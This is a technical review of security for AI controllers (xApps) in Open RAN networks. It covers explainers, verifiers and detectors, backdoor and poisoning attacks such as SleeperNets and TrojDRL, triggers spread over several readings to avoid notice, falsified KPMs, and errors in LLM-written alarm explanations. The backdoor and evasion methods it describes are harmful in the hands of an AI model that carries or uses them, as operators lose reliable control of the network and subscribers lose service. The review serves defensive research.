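The team tested it on Colosseum, a large emulator that reproduces radio conditions with real radio hardware. The scenario had 42 phones and 7 base stations, placed according to a real network in Rome. Both agents changed the resource blocks and the scheduling together in about half of all steps and repeated their previous action in only about 5%. Throughput usually fell when the broadband agent changed the resource blocks but kept the scheduling. This surprised the researchers, who describe the agent as using such changes to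 reduce throughput.

That description is too strong, because the graph records what followed an action, which is not always what the action caused. For example, if an agent gives broadband more capacity whenever demand rises, the graph will record full buffers after that action, even though the extra capacity helped to empty them.

The graph can also correct the agent. Suppose the average reward has recently been 0.6 and the agent proposes an action that has usually led to a reward of 0.4. EXPLORA checks the actions that have previously followed the current one, and if one of them has usually led to 0.7, it sends that one to the base station instead. This kind of steering raised the median bitrate by 4% and the tail of the distribution by 10%.

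*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, accurately describes EXPLORA as a way to detect and replace actions that degrade performance. Fiandrino and colleagues did not test whether it protects against attacks, though a reader could assume it does because a backdoored xApp also takes such actions. They name attacks as one reason why opaque agents are a problem, and mention that operators could use the graph to block dangerous actions for security. They implemented steering instead, and compared agents with and without it in a network that was not under attack.

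If a backdoor made the agent choose an action that EXPLORA's graph already linked to poor service, steering might replace it. But the graph has no record of actions the agent has never taken. EXPLORA also reads its KPMs from the same database as the agent, so an attacker who falsifies an entry corrupts the input to both. False readings that persist while EXPLORA is building its graph become part of it.

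### A second model that checks the first

Some of the same researchers later argued that explanations are not enough (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025, *On AI Verification in Open RAN*). An operator has to meet targets for delay, packet loss, fairness and energy use, and an explanation does not guarantee any of them. For example, knowing why an agent gives the urgent slice too few resources does not give that slice more. The researchers therefore propose verification, which means checking that a model behaves as it should. Formal proofs for such agents take too long for a running network, partly because each decision affects the next, so they use a check that needs less computation.

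Their verifier infers a user's slice from that user's KPMs, and the operator can check the result because it already knows the correct slice. An agent that works properly gives each slice a recognisable pattern of resources, so a user whose readings look like those of another slice suggests that something has changed. The verifier can flag readings that drift from a slice's usual range, users who appear to be in the wrong slice, and similar readings that it assigns to different slices at different times.

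The team built the verifier from decision trees, using less than 0.1% of the samples that had trained the agent. It was right for 82% of 10,000 samples with the broadband agent and for 91% with the agent that favours urgent traffic. Accuracy was lower with the broadband agent because readings in the broadband and sensor slices overlap more under that agent. The dataset also contained few samples for the broadband agent, so the team produced the rest with a generative network, and the 82% is partly based on synthetic users.

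These rates are good for a classifier but low for an alarm. If the verifier checked each user at every decision, four times a second, an 18% error rate would produce about 43 false flags per user per minute, and a 9% rate about 22. An operator would have to wait for several mismatches in a row before reacting, and a user in unusual but harmless conditions could produce many in a row.

Soundrarajan and colleagues did not test the verifier under attack. They define verification as checking a model under expected conditions, such as the absence of adversarial inputs, and state that it checks for consistent behaviour without offering a formal guarantee. Because the verifier receives the same readings as the agent, it could detect falsified KPMs that make a broadband user look like a sensor, but it would probably miss those that stay within the normal range of the user's own slice. A flag identifies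 the user and the slice, and an engineer could follow the trees to see which readings led to it, though this is laborious with an ensemble of many trees.

### What a backdoor does to a live network

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Poison an xApp* how much damage a backdoored agent can do. They poisoned the training of xApps that allocate capacity to slices, using recorded data from the Colosseum emulator, and then ran the xApps on a near-real-time RIC controlling a live network on the emulator. The attacker activates the backdoor by altering the data that the base station sends over the E2 interface.

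The stronger of the two attack methods, SleeperNets, reached a success rate of about 0.9. In the live network, user throughput fell by 87% on average. An attacker could use such a backdoor to favour one company's subscribers over a competitor's. The team also made the trigger harder to notice by spreading it over several KPMs, so that no single reading has to look unusual.

### Projecting the readings onto normal behaviour

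Uddin and colleagues propose a defence that cleans the suspect xApp's inputs and leaves the xApp itself unchanged. Their xApp receives eight KPMs over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The KPMs are the bitrate, the block error rate and the coding scheme, each for uplink and downlink, plus the received signal power and the signal-to-noise ratio.

Because these readings are strongly correlated, clean data do not spread evenly over all 160 dimensions. The defender collects clean windows in a test cell without attackers and computes the 20 directions in which they vary most, which together form the clean space. In operation, the defence replaces each new window with the nearest point in the clean space and passes that point to the xApp. It raises an alarm when the distance between the original window and its replacement, called the residual, exceeds the 99th percentile for clean windows.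 About 1% of clean windows therefore trigger a false alarm, or about one every 25 seconds at four decisions a second.

An example with two readings shows what this can and cannot do. Suppose the bitrate and the coding scheme are scaled so that 0 is the average, and in clean data they always rise and fall together by the same amount. The clean space is then the line where the two are equal. The table starts from an average moment, when both are 0.

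| What the attacker does | What the xApp receives after cleaning | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the bitrate by 1, lowers the coding scheme by 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.41 |
| Lowers both by 1 | −1 and −1 | 0 |
| Lowers only the coding scheme by 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.71 |

The defence removes the first change completely. It passes on the second unaltered and raises no alarm, because falsified readings of this kind look exactly like those from a phone with a poor signal.

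In their main experiment, Uddin and colleagues kept the trigger entirely outside the clean space. The defence then restored all of the lost performance for four kinds of backdoor, and the alarm separated triggered windows from clean ones with an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00. Eight clean samples were enough to estimate the clean space. But the researchers created this favourable condition themselves by computing a harmful change to the KPMs and deleting the part inside the clean space, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

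They then tested the full change, which lowers the bitrate and the coding scheme and raises the error rate. They also tried an autoencoder trained only on clean windows. It rebuilds each window before the xApp receives it and can capture curved patterns that a projection cannot.

| Backdoor | Share of the trigger outside the clean space | Performance recovered by projection | Performance recovered by autoencoder |
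|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The projection failed against three of the four backdoors. Its alarm did about as well as guessing for Q-Incept (AUC 0.52) and TrojDRL (0.53), and little better for SleeperNets (0.62). Some triggered windows had a smaller residual than clean ones because the false readings were closer to typical behaviour than the real readings were.

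A small neural network could still detect the triggers. Its inputs were ratios between KPMs, checks of whether the readings were physically consistent, and statistics of the window, and it separated clean from triggered windows without error in all four cases. However, it was trained on labelled examples of the same triggers, which an operator does not have before an attack. The autoencoder is more practical because it needs only clean data. The evaluation is also simplified, since the xApp chooses between only two actions, one that maintains service and one that degrades it.

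The defense needs uncontaminated data to estimate the clean space. When 10% of the windows used for the estimate contained the attack, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the estimate included the attacker's changes as normal variation.

An operator can see from the alarm that a window is suspicious but not which KPM is false, because the alarm reduces 160 differences to one number. Listing the differences for each KPM would not solve this. In the last row of the two-reading table, the attacker altered only the coding scheme, but the difference between the original and the cleaned readings is +0.5 for the bitrate and −0.5 for the coding scheme, so both readings look equally wrong. An operator would need a separate measurement of one of them to determine which is false.

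### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) look for the backdoor before the attacker uses it. They consider a controller that assigns phones to cells and sets transmission power, and an attacker who owns one of the phones. The trigger is a sequence of measurements that this phone reports over several steps, so checking each report separately could miss it.

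The defender runs the controller in a simulator and acts as the malicious phone. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in programs that play Go. It tries sequences of behaviour, records how far each one lowers the controller's reward, and tries more variations of the sequences that lowered it most. A sequence counts as a trigger if it disconnects an innocent phone whose signal had been stable. The defender needs neither the controller's internals nor clean data, so the method suits an operator using a vendor's closed xApp.

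Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches of up to 1,000 simulated episodes each, and compared the method with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one trigger.

| How often the backdoor responds to its trigger | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
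| Moderately often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean controllers, so finding one is strong evidence that a vendor's controller has a backdoor. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the controller is clean, because about a quarter of searches for the stealthiest backdoors missed them. Repeating the search would lower the miss rate to about 2% after three attempts, if the attempts were independent and every backdoor were equally hard to find. Results varied considerably between backdoors, so the rate is higher for the hardest ones.

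The operator can also use the results in the running network. When a phone's behaviour comes close to a known trigger, the method simulates alternatives to the controller's action and sends the best one. This takes about 26 milliseconds. In the simulated network, it restored at least 95% of the data rate that phones had with a clean controller. A real deployment would need a simulator that matches the network's current state closely enough to rank the alternatives correctly.

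A trigger from this search gives an engineer a pattern of behaviour by one phone to look for, which a residual does not. It resembles the planted trigger but is not identical to it. For the stealthiest backdoors, recovered sequences were about 25% closer to the true one than ordinary behaviour was. A match could point to a suspicious phone, but it does not identify a false entry in the RIC's database. Chen and colleagues tested triggers hidden in single inputs only as small patches in video game images.

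### When honest xApps get in each other's way

All these defences treat a loss of performance, or something close to it, as the sign of an attack. In an open network, xApps from different vendors can cause the same loss without any attacker. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, set out the O-RAN Alliance's three types of conflict:

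- In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter. For example, a slicing xApp and a load-balancing xApp both change the number of resource blocks.
- In an indirect conflict, two xApps set different parameters that affect the same KPM. One changes the resource blocks and another the transmission power, and both affect throughput.
- In an implicit conflict, the xApps pursue different goals, but one xApp's parameter influences the other's. An xApp that narrows a cell's bandwidth also reduces the number of resource blocks that a slicing xApp can hand out.

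An operator can find direct conflicts by comparing the parameters that each xApp controls. Indirect and implicit conflicts depend on how the network responds, and researchers have built SHAP-based tools to find them.

Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues (2025), in *XAI4C*, simulated a DRL xApp that divides capacity between a broadband slice and an urgent slice, while one xApp saves energy by reducing the available resource blocks and another limits the coding scheme. When a KPM worsens, their tool computes SHAP values for the recent decisions and compares them with the values from similar conditions in the past:

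distance for a feature = | SHAP value now − SHAP value then |

A simple classifier uses these distances to decide whether the xApps are in conflict or the radio conditions have worsened. The distances were larger and more variable during conflicts. If the classifier detects a conflict, the tool adjusts the parameter with the largest distance, for example by restoring some resource blocks to the slicing xApp.

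The classifier was 61% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Varshney and colleagues report a 30% improvement over a benchmark. The benchmark must therefore have scored below 50%, whether they mean 30% or 30 percentage points. The tool needed 10 time steps of data to reach its decision, and the benchmark needed 17. The mitigation improved performance in the simulation, but the researchers acknowledge that the low accuracy limits it.

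The classifier has no category for an attack. If a malicious xApp falsified the throughput readings, the tool would have to label the result as either a conflict or bad radio conditions. If it labeled the result a conflict, it would change a parameter that a benign xApp had set correctly, so the attacker could use the tool to disrupt the network further.

Sharma, Sun and their co-authors are more cautious about SHAP because it shows correlations, not causes. They trained a model to predict three KPMs from four control parameters, used SHAP to find parameters that affect the same KPM, and then estimated the causal effects with statistical methods that adjust for the influence of other parameters. Raising the transmission power by 1 decibel increased spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of radio spectrum) by 0.00251 on average, and widening the bandwidth by 1 MHz decreased it by 0.00320.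 If one xApp made the first change and another made the second, efficiency would fall by about 0.0007, although neither xApp had malfunctioned.

The causal analysis still depends on SHAP, because the researchers used SHAP scores to choose which causal links to examine. SHAP gave bandwidth almost no importance for throughput, so the analysis left out that link. Engineers would expect bandwidth to affect throughput, and the researchers suggest that the strong effect of transmission power hid this in their data. The data came from simulating one base station and one phone, with randomly chosen parameters instead of running xApps.

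### Telling a conflict from an attack

If throughput in a slice drops and the operator has ruled out a hardware fault, the cause may be an attack that leaves every stored reading true. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) describes an attacker who jams transmissions so that slices miss their service targets. The agent's rewards fall, and because it keeps learning in operation, it learns the wrong lessons about which actions work. Once the jamming stops, the agent gradually relearns, which also erases the evidence of the attack. An explanation of any one action would correctly show how the agent responded to genuine readings.

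The possible causes differ in what an operator would find on inspection.

| Cause of the drop | Stored KPMs | Slicing xApp's choices | Effect of suspending the other xApps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor radio conditions | True | Normal | None |
| Conflict with an honest energy-saving xApp | True | Normal | Service recovers |
| Backdoor in the slicing xApp | Partly false | Harmful while the trigger is present | None, unless one of them inserts the trigger |
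| Jamming that misleads the agent's learning | True | Gradually worse | None |

Attributions help mainly with the third column, and only if the operator knows what normal choices look like. The operator can check whether a KPM is true by comparing the database with the base station's own records, unless the attacker has also compromised the base station. Suspending xApps one at a time is more informative, but each suspension disables a function while customers are using the network. The results can also mislead. If service recovers when the energy-saving xApp stops, that xApp may have been conflicting with the slicing xApp or inserting the trigger.

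## Running prototypes and the time limits of the controller

An explainer that works on recorded data may still be too slow for the near-real-time RIC. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, an explanation there may have to accompany the control action.

Several teams have built prototypes on laboratory RICs to find out what fits into that time. These tests can show whether the software works alongside the RIC's other applications and how much time and computing power it uses, but they must include an active attacker to show how well it protects a network. Osman Tugay Basaran and Falko Dressler of the Technical University of Berlin have built two explainers for the RIC but tested neither under attack.

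### A trained shortcut to SHAP values

Basaran and Dressler, in *XAInomaly*, explain the alarms of an anomaly detector. Four xApps work together:

1. The detector flags phones whose readings look abnormal.
2. A quality predictor estimates the throughput that a flagged phone would get in neighbouring cells.
3. The explainer computes which readings raised the alarm, and a score for how reliable that explanation is.
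4. A traffic-steering xApp uses the estimates and the score to decide whether to move the phone.

The detector is a contractive autoencoder, a variant of the autoencoder in the signalling-storm study. An ordinary autoencoder can learn the noise in its training data along with the patterns. The contractive version discourages this with a penalty during training:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖∂*z*/∂*x*‖²

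Here *x* is the input, *x̂* the rebuilt input and *z* the compressed version. The first term rewards the model for keeping the details it needs to rebuild the input. The second measures how much *z* changes when *x* changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of this term. For the few labelled training records, Basaran and Dressler add a third term that penalises wrong classifications.

The detector has 8,180 trainable parameters, compared with 30,491 in the researchers' previous one. Its accuracy, averaged over normal and anomalous records, was 80.2% after training with 100 labels and 91.2% with all labels. Its reduced sensitivity to small changes might also make evasion attacks harder, but the researchers leave attacks to future work.

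To explain the alarms quickly, they adapted fastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a second neural network to predict the SHAP values, so that a single pass replaces thousands of runs of the detector. Each training step picks a record and a random set of features. It adds up the predicted SHAP values of those features, compares the sum with the change in the detector's output when only those features are available, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

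In the storm detector example, reading A alone raises the score by 0.4, reading B alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.8. If the network predicts 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, the predictions add up to 0.6, which is 0.2 less than the combined effect. A correction step therefore adds 0.1 to each, giving 0.5 and 0.3, the exact Shapley values.

Basaran and Dressler's version, fastSHAP-C, adds the reliability score that the traffic-steering xApp requests. The score is the average gap between the detector's output and the output reconstructed from the attributions, so a low score is good, although they also write that a high one indicates accuracy. A more serious problem is that the score measures how well the explainer imitates the detector, so a false alarm would get a perfect score if its attributions reproduced the detector's output exactly. The traffic-steering xApp therefore cannot use the score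 to determine whether the phone really has a problem.

### What the shortcut saves

On a 12-core processor, the standard sampled version of SHAP took 320.4 seconds for the older detector, fastSHAP took 48.0 seconds and fastSHAP-C took 33.6 seconds. With the new detector, fastSHAP-C took 22.1 seconds. The researchers advertise a 34% advantage over competing methods, but this is the drop from 33.6 to 22.1 seconds, which comes from changing the detector. On the older detector, fastSHAP-C took 30% less time than fastSHAP. The researchers do not state how many explanations these times cover.

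They also timed the explanation of one hour and six hours of network data. These are the results for the new detector:

| Processor | SHAP, 1 hour | fastSHAP-C, 1 hour | SHAP, 6 hours | fastSHAP-C, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cores | 10.13 s | 5.79 s | 37.25 s | 11.21 s |
| 97 cores | 8.21 s | 3.50 s | 29.18 s | 8.23 s |

The shortcut was 1.7 to 3.5 times as fast. The journal article also lists SHAP times for the older detector, which make the gain look larger. But in an earlier conference version, Basaran and Dressler attribute the same figures to other researchers, who studied a 4G network.

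Processing six hours of data took only about twice as long as processing one hour, so a large part of the time must be fixed. If the rest grows in proportion to the data, the 12-core processor needed about 4.7 seconds to start and 1.1 seconds for each hour of data. The explainer can therefore easily keep up with the stream. These measurements do not show how soon after a single alarm its explanation would arrive.

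The shortcut is less accurate than the slower methods, though it picked the same most important feature in more than 80% of cases. Basaran and Dressler warn that it may misjudge records that are very different from the training data, and recommend the slower method for forensic work on suspicious records. This matters for security because falsified readings are often unusual, so the fast explanation may be least reliable for the records an operator most needs explained.

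The prototype ran on the O-RAN Software Community's RIC with readings from a simulator. The power, quality and signal-to-noise ratio of the phone's signal influenced the alarms most. A typical explanation is therefore that the phone has poor reception, which helps with steering traffic but gives no information about an attack.

### Explaining on the radio's own GPU

For their second explainer, presented in *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) used real radio equipment and a commercial 5G phone mounted on a remote-controlled robot. An NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU) ran both the base station's signal processing and the machine learning models.

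One xApp predicts a phone's download throughput from its recent readings and writes the prediction to the shared database. The explainer, another xApp, then fetches the prediction and the readings, computes an explanation, and sends it to a dashboard or a log.

The explanation combines two of the methods described earlier. The predictor's attention weights show which of the last five time steps received the most attention, but not which reading mattered. The explainer therefore adds integrated gradients, computed in five steps that each need only one backward pass through the model.

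| Explanation | Time for prediction | Time for explanation | Total | GPU load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 ms | – | 5.3 ms | 63% |
| Attention only | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 70% |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 5.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 73% |
| SHAP with 16 samples | 5.2 ms | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms | 86% |

The SHAP row is an estimate based on offline timing with similar inputs and a projected GPU load. Even with 16 samples, the attributions varied from run to run, and using enough samples to stabilise them took too long. The researchers advise keeping SHAP for offline audits, such as checking whether the network treats users fairly, and using attention alone only as a rough monitor because it reflects the model poorly.

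The combined method takes less than 10 milliseconds, but that total excludes the time readings take to reach the RIC. In the interference experiment of Chiejina and colleagues, that step took 52 milliseconds of a 56-millisecond loop. The explanation would add only about 5% to that loop, so the delay is small for most xApps, but the combined method's timing does not show that a complete 10-millisecond loop is possible.

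Computing integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that keeps its xApp closed would have to supply the explainer too. The GPU also has to finish the radio processing on time. Basaran and Dressler report the average load but not whether explanations ever delayed the radio signal, which could happen in a cell with many phones.

Controllers that learn by trial and error can also be explained quickly. In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) explain agents that act partly on forecasts by combining symbolic descriptions of the readings with a graph for each KPM. They report explanations in under a millisecond, more than 200 times faster than existing methods. SHAP could take hours, even with an A100, to give an overall picture of one of the slicing agents of Fiandrino and colleagues, while the 15 milliseconds in the table were for a rough explanation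 of one prediction.

### One budget for the control loop

The KPM loop of Chiejina and colleagues takes 55.8 milliseconds without an explanation. That would leave about 44 milliseconds for an explanation in a 100-millisecond loop, 194 in the 250-millisecond decision interval of the slicing xApp that Fiandrino and colleagues studied, and 944 in the full second allowed on the near-real-time RIC. The KPM loop already exceeds a 10-millisecond limit.

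The total explanation time depends on how many explanations each control loop needs. A slicing xApp makes one decision for a whole cell, whereas a traffic-steering xApp may make a prediction for every phone. The table multiplies the times from the GPU experiment by the number of phones, assuming that the explainer handles the phones one after another. A GPU could process some of them together, which would reduce the larger times.

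| Method | One prediction | 50 phones | 500 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.6 ms | 30 ms | 300 ms |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 2.8 ms | 140 ms | 1.4 s |
| SHAP with 16 samples | 15 ms | 750 ms | 7.5 s |

Integrated gradients and a rough SHAP estimate are both fast enough to explain a single decision before the controller acts on it, in any of the three loops. For 500 phones, only attention can be computed within a second. Nobody can read an explanation that quickly, so a program would have to decide whether to block the action, using a rule like the one in the signalling-storm study. That rule flagged 9.7% of normal inputs, and blocking about a tenth of legitimate actions would probably do more harm than most attacks.

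The times are also averages over 100 runs, but a step that blocks an action must meet its deadline nearly every time. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a proposal for protecting networks of connected devices, recommends also reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles and not letting explanations delay an urgent response without a specific reason. The same advice makes sense for a RIC.

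If the explainer runs only on records that trigger an alarm, and the network does not wait for it, SHAP's 15 milliseconds per record is fast enough, and even a second would be. A trained shortcut such as fastSHAP-C would also work if it proves fast enough on a single alarm. However, a flood of alarms could overwhelm the explainer. If an attacker falsified the readings of 500 phones every second, SHAP would need 7.5 seconds of computing for each second of the attack. The queue would keep growing, so the operator would have to explain only a sample of the alarms.

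SHAP with many samples, SHAP over a whole dataset and logic-based explanations of complicated models belong in the investigation after an incident, when they can take hours to run. This only works if the operator has saved the readings, the exact version of the model and the background data, because the RIC's database will have changed by then.

rApps have much longer time limits. If the non-real-time RIC revises a policy every few minutes, there is time for any of these methods except the ones that take hours.

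### Defences that repair or filter the readings

A defence without an explainer can use all of its available time for detection. In *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025) installed a malicious xApp on an open-source testbed, where it altered KPMs to mislead a detection xApp. The two attacks were BIM, which the storm study also used, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong output.

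Their defence xApp looks for anomalies in the sequence of readings, combines the outputs of several neural networks, and checks the models' gradients for signs of tampering.

| Attack | Accuracy before the attack | Under attack | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 92% | 16% | up to 84% |
| BIM | 92% | about 10% | 93% |

The recovery is large, and the attack and defence ran together on a RIC. The 93% is slightly higher than the original accuracy, so it may measure how well the defence detects BIM rather than how well the detection xApp has recovered. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, about one answer in six was still wrong in the best case.

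The researchers who introduced the poisoning detector in *KPI Poisoning* have since built it into a running RIC. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, combine three safeguards on FlexRIC, connected to a commercial emulator of base stations and phones:

- An inspector searches every incoming E2 message for the patterns of 100 known attacks. It takes 0.13 milliseconds on average for a message that carries KPMs.
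- A neural network looks for falsified KPMs in sequences of ten records. It runs as an xApp and passes only clean records to the database that the other xApps read.
- An integrity check sends each xApp a random number every five seconds. The xApp must return a hash (a short fingerprint) computed from that number and its own program code, which the RIC compares with the expected one.

The neural network detected between 98.0% and 99.4% of the falsified records and flagged at most 0.02% of the genuine ones. It took 0.15 milliseconds per record, or 7.1 milliseconds for 50 phones and 74.2 milliseconds for 500. This delayed the readings by about the same amount, which is acceptable in the test's one-second loop. Under the time budget above, 74 milliseconds would also fit a 250-millisecond loop but not a 100-millisecond one.

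Alimohammadi and colleagues let very time-sensitive xApps bypass the check and read the raw data. This is reasonable for performance, but it leaves those xApps unprotected.

The false-alarm rate of 0.01% is far lower than the storm study's 9.7%. If an attacker altered 1 record in 1,000, about nine in ten alarms would be genuine. But 500 phones reporting every second would still produce a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

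Results would probably be worse in practice because the falsified values were again random draws from inflated statistics, and the network had trained on attacks of the same kind. Its inputs also included each phone's identifier, so it may have learned partly which phones the attacker targeted.

The three alarms differ in how much information they give the operator. A matching pattern identifies a known attack and a wrong hash identifies an xApp whose code has changed, so neither alarm needs an explainer. However, a new attack matches no known pattern, and an xApp that the vendor delivered with a backdoor passes the integrity check because its code has not changed. The neural network can catch unfamiliar falsifications, but its alarm does not include reasons. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may undermine operators' trust and complicate incident response, and suggest adding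 explanations or simple statistical thresholds.

### Detecting storms at the base station

In *RadioShield* (2026), Abed Zadeh, Siniarski and colleagues propose moving detection out of the RIC and into a small application on the distributed unit. The application detects signalling storms from radio measurements such as the signal-to-noise ratio, error rates and coding schemes.

The laboratory network had two distributed units and three laptops with 5G modems. In a reboot storm, the laptops disconnected and reconnected every 5, 7 and 10 seconds. In a handover storm, the researchers switched one distributed unit off and on every one to two minutes, which forced the laptops to move to the other. They recorded each storm for 30 minutes and trained six types of classifier on the recordings.

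The best classifier, a set of decision trees that used 24 radio measurements, distinguished storms from normal operation with 99.4% accuracy. It was 99.5% accurate at distinguishing normal operation, reboot storms and handover storms. A classifier of the same type that used network messages captured at the central unit reached 97.9% on the two-way task but only 55.7% on the three-way task.

In the second task, the classifier averaged 34% correct over the three classes, no better than one that ignores its input. Abed Zadeh and colleagues conclude that the two storms look alike in the higher layers of the network, but this cannot fully explain the result. The simpler task shows that storms can be detected from the messages, and a classifier that recognised normal operation but only guessed between the two storms would average about 67%. An error in the labels or the data preparation for the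 second task is a more likely cause.

The trees produced their outputs within microseconds, but each radio record summarises a full second, so they could not raise an alarm until that second ended. The researchers nevertheless present the trees' speed as a way to stop a storm microseconds after it begins. The two-ratio rule of Nguyen and colleagues detected its storm in about 90 milliseconds.

The storms were also small. Three laptops reconnecting at those intervals produce about 0.44 connections per second, compared with 132 requests per second in the Ericsson experiments. A few disconnections change the average readings a great deal in a laboratory cell with three devices, but hundreds of normal phones could hide them in a busy cell. The team plans larger tests that include crowds of legitimate devices, and has not yet added a response to the alarms.

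If the distinction between storm types proves reliable, it gives the operator a reason for each alarm without an explainer. When many devices keep reconnecting, the operator should limit them, while repeated handovers point to a failing or compromised distributed unit.

### How close the prototypes came to an attack on a live network

| Prototype | Source of the readings | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| XAInomaly | Simulator | None |
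| XAI-on-RAN | One phone on a real radio link | None |
| Defence xApp | Open-source testbed | Malicious xApp changes the KPMs |
| Multi-layer defence | Emulator with 50 or 500 phones | Malicious messages, falsified KPMs, changed xApp code |
| RadioShield | Three laptops on a real radio link | Reboot and handover storms |

Two prototypes have explainers and three others were tested under attack, but none was tested with both. Operators therefore have no measurement of what an explainer contributes during an attack. An attack also changes the conditions under which the researchers measured the times, because it can cause many alarms at once, compete for the same processors, or target the explainer itself.

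None of the tests took place on a commercial network. The emulator used for the multi-layer defence left out fading and interference, which make genuine readings irregular and could raise the false-alarm rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues expect processing time to keep growing in proportion to the number of phones, but they have not tested more than 500. A dense network may have over 1,000.

### Choosing an alarm without an explanation

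These detectors produce a result sooner than attribution methods do, and for falsified KPMs they have a much lower false-alarm rate than attributions have achieved on an O-RAN detector. One detector can also protect several xApps without access to the vendor's models, whereas an attribution alarm has to run on each model separately.

Without an explanation, a flag on a record does not show which reading is false, so the operator's engineers have to check each reading against the base station's own logs. A detector that keeps flagging the same busy station every evening is also harder to correct if nobody knows what triggers the flags.

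Losing the explanation matters most when the response is disruptive. In the multi-layer defence, the operator sets a policy for each alarm, such as discarding the record in every case, reporting moderate and large deviations, and also blocking the base station component that sent a large one. Discarding one record does little harm, so an unexplained alarm is enough to justify it. Blocking a component cuts it off from the controller, and the company that runs it will want to know why. Unless the attack is already causing serious harm, that decision can wait a few seconds for SHAP to show which readings triggered the alarm.

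## Language models that put an alarm into words

SHAP can show an operator which readings triggered an alarm, but an engineer still has to work out what the scores mean. A detector with 42 inputs produces a table of 42 scores for each alarm. Several teams therefore pass the scores to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which writes a short explanation of the alarm and suggests a response.

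In the usual pipeline, a small, fast detector raises the alarm, and SHAP or LIME then scores how much each input contributed to it. A program puts the readings, the scores and some background into a prompt, and a language model writes an explanation from it. The language model has no access to the detector, so its explanation depends on those scores.

### One alarm from detector to text

Chatzimiltis, Shojafar and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs*, designed such a pipeline for denial-of-service attacks, in which devices flood the network with traffic. Their data came from a 5G test network with three cells and nine devices, and up to five of the devices launched floods. The network recorded each device's KPMs every five seconds, and 1.7% of the 686,009 records came from attacks.

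The detector is an xApp, a small neural network that takes 14 KPMs over three time steps and classifies them as normal or anomalous in 0.03 milliseconds. It sends its output and the KPMs to an rApp, which runs SHAP and LIME and then calls the language model. The researchers chose an rApp because a large language model can be too slow for the near-real-time RIC, and because its text only advises the operator. They tested the parts on recorded data and have not yet run them on a RIC.

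The prompt contains the 42 readings, the detector's output, the SHAP and LIME scores, and each KPM's average in normal and in attack traffic. It also contains instructions to write a summary, estimate the likelihood of a false alarm, and suggest possible countermeasures. The table shows the main readings for one correct alarm, averaged over the three time steps and scaled from 0 to 1. The last column is the sum of each KPM's SHAP values, where a positive number pushed the detector towards "anomalous".

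| KPM | Flagged device | Normal average | Attack average | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downlink transmissions | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | +0.38 |
| Uplink bitrate | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.19 |
| Uplink transmissions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Downlink bitrate | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.001 | +0.17 |
| Uplink retransmissions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.10 |
| Downlink coding scheme | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

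The language model's output correctly described a device that sends a lot and receives little. It also included the good signal and the possibility that the device was just uploading a large file. The suggested responses were to monitor the device, check its session data and limit its traffic if the pattern continued.

But several details were wrong. The text lists low downlink transmissions and a low downlink coding scheme as signs of an attack. The transmissions were at their normal average, and the coding scheme was well above its average. The text also contradicts itself by later giving the high coding scheme as a reason to doubt the alarm. It lists the uplink bitrate first among the reasons for the alarm, although the downlink transmissions contributed twice as much according to SHAP.

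The text also gives a 15% to 25% chance that the alarm is false, but nothing in the prompt supports that figure. The detector missed 6.31% of attacks and flagged 0.05% of normal inputs. Given the proportion of attacks in the dataset, about 3% of its alarms would be false. An individual alarm can be more likely to be false than the average one, but the language model had no way to calculate how much more likely.

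### What the examples taught the language model

For a later alarm, Chatzimiltis and colleagues added two examples with handwritten answers to the prompt. The language model then wrote that SHAP and LIME disagree about the uplink bitrate in the last time step, when in fact they agree. The latest step is T2 in the SHAP table but t-0 in LIME, which counts backwards. The language model matched T2 with t-2, the earliest step. The handwritten answers contain the same error, and one describes a reading of 0.34 as matching an attack average of 0.16.

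The language model recommended limiting the uplink, checking the logs, keeping the record for retraining, and watching for similar devices. These steps were almost the same as those in the handwritten answer about an attack. The alarm was also nearly identical to the one in that example, with an uplink bitrate of 0.43 in both, so the test shows little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

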